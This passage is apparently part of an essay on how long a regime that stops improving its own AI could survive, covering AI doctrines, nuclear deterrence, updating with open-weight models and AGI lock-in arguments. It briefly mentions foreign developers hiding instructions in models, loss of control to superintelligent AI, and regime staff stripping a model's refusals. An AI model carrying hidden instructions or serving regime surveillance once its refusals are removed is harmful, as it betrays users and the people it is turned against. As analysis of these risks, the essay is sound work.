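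How soon a regime that freezes its AI would be in danger depends on how AI develops elsewhere, which experts dispute. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts their predictions into three groups. Those who hold the "dominance doctrine" think that once AI does most AI research, the leader's advantage will keep growing until it can easily disarm everyone else. A regime that froze its AI while others kept improving theirs might then have only a few years. Under the "replacement doctrine", AI takes over many jobs but gives no state weapons that defeat all others, so a well-armed regime could last for decades. Those who hold the "extinction doctrine" expect people to lose control of superintelligent AI. Freezing its own AI would not protect the regime from this, because the AI that escaped could be someone else's.

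Nuclear weapons are the usual way to deter a stronger enemy. North Korea's economy and conventional forces are far behind South Korea's, yet its government has survived. A nuclear state does not have to match its rivals' technology as long as some of its warheads would reach their targets.

Better AI could make that less certain. Against 100 warheads, a missile defence with a 95 percent chance of stopping each one would almost certainly let at least one through. To have a 90 percent chance of stopping them all, it would need to be 99.9 percent reliable against each. But if the attacker first destroyed 90 of the warheads on the ground, 99 percent reliability against the remaining ten would give the same chance. The attacker could therefore combine better sensors, hacking and missile defence without perfecting any of them. Amadori and colleagues cite Leopold Aschenbrenner's prediction that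 superintelligence will bring a military advantage "decisive even against nuclear deterrents".

Nobody has shown that AI can prevent nuclear retaliation, and few leaders would risk a city on a 90 percent chance that it could. If a nuclear-armed state's AI stops improving, deterrence will probably protect the state for longer than its other defences will. But *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that a state which expects its rivals to acquire an effective missile defence may feel pressure to attack before they have it. Deterrence also does little against hacking, sanctions or support for exiles, and most states have no nuclear weapons.

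A regime that leads the world in AI when it freezes its AI has an advantage, but soon loses it. If it is two years ahead, its rivals need at most two years to catch up at their existing pace, and less if they can copy its methods. Under the dominance doctrine, the gap widens only because the leader keeps improving its AI. So a leader could safely freeze only after using its advantage to stop everyone else's AI programmes, by threats or by force. Some of the experts quoted by Amadori and colleagues expect that a leader might do this.

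The regime would then have to keep stopping others from building AI as good as its own. If the cost of doing so fell every year, a secret project would need fewer chips and would be harder to find. Banning AI research worldwide would slow the fall in cost, but the regime's AI would have to enforce the ban without improving. Amadori and colleagues add that it is unclear whether a state that won an AI race could stay stable at home.

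### Updating with other people's models

A regime can get better models without training them. Some developers publish the weights of their models, and the best of these open-weight models, mostly Chinese, are some months behind the leading closed ones. Once the regime has downloaded a model, the developer cannot take it back.

Installing new open-weight models would keep the regime's lag about the same instead of letting it grow every year. If open-weight models trail the leaders by eight months and the regime takes four months to test and install each one, it will stay about a year behind. A regime that never updated would be five years behind after five years. Newer models can also do the same work on fewer chips, so updates could make up for a shrinking fleet. A regime that lost 9 percent of its chips a year would need only about 10 percent more work from each remaining chip annually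 to keep its total output constant.

The regime would need some skilled staff to adopt new models, though far fewer than to train them. The staff would have to fit the serving software to each new model and check that the model worked with the regime's files and cameras. They might also have to stop the model from refusing the regime's requests. A new model may be too large for old chips, or its developer may have written its software for newer ones.

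Trust is a bigger problem. A foreign developer, or the government behind it, could hide instructions in a model that it expected a hostile regime to use. The regime would need good testers to find them, and even they might fail. It could reduce the danger by using the new model to write code and analyse documents while keeping its old, familiar model in control of weapons and the police.

Developers may also stop publishing weights if their commercial or political reasons for doing so change, and governments may forbid it if the models become dangerous enough. While new open-weight models remain available, they are probably the best way for a regime that has stopped improving its own AI to avoid falling behind. But the regime's opponents at home can use the same models, so the models help it keep up with rival states more than they help it against those opponents.

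### Could a frozen regime last for centuries?

Some researchers think advanced AI could keep a government in power almost indefinitely. Holden Karnofsky has argued that it could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, on his blog Cold Takes, he admits that this part of the argument is "pretty hand-wavy" and relies partly on informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel. Riedel later wrote a much fuller version, *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), with Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman.

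Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI could deal with each of the reasons why institutions change or fall. Rulers die, and their successors want different things. Subordinates rebel or gradually lose interest in the founders' aims. Enemies conquer the state, or a disaster destroys it.

Computers can preserve an institution's goals exactly. They can store several copies of a file, compare them regularly and correct any copy that differs from the majority. If each copy of a piece of data has a 1 percent chance of an error between checks, a majority of three copies will be wrong about 0.03 percent of the time, and a majority of seven about once in three million. The file could describe the founders' values, or it could be an AI that understands those values and can judge cases the founders never imagined.

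AGI systems could then do all the institution's work. They do not age, and if any drifted from the institution's goals, it could restore them from an earlier copy. If they were loyal to begin with, there would be nobody inside to rebel. Copies in many places would survive a local disaster. The argument that the institution could also withstand outside threats assumes that it is dominant, for instance because most of the world's economic and military powers had agreed to set it up and let it defend itself. Under those conditions, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it could pursue its goals for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

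Parts of this argument apply well to a regime whose AI no longer improves, because the regime never has to pass its goals on to a new model that might be less loyal.

But the argument assumes AI that can do everything people do, and today's AI cannot. If a regime stopped improving its AI now, its officials and soldiers would still grow old, and it would face the usual struggles over succession. The argument also assumes that nobody outside is strong enough to interfere, which becomes less true each year if the regime's rivals keep improving their AI.

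Hardware also limits how long such a regime could last. Repairs and spare parts could keep installed chips running for decades, but not for millions of years. To last that long, a regime would have to keep making chips, even if it never changed their design. It would need factories, mines and power plants, run either by Cotra's self-sufficient AI or by people. A regime that stopped at today's level of AI would need people, because today's AI can't run these facilities alone.
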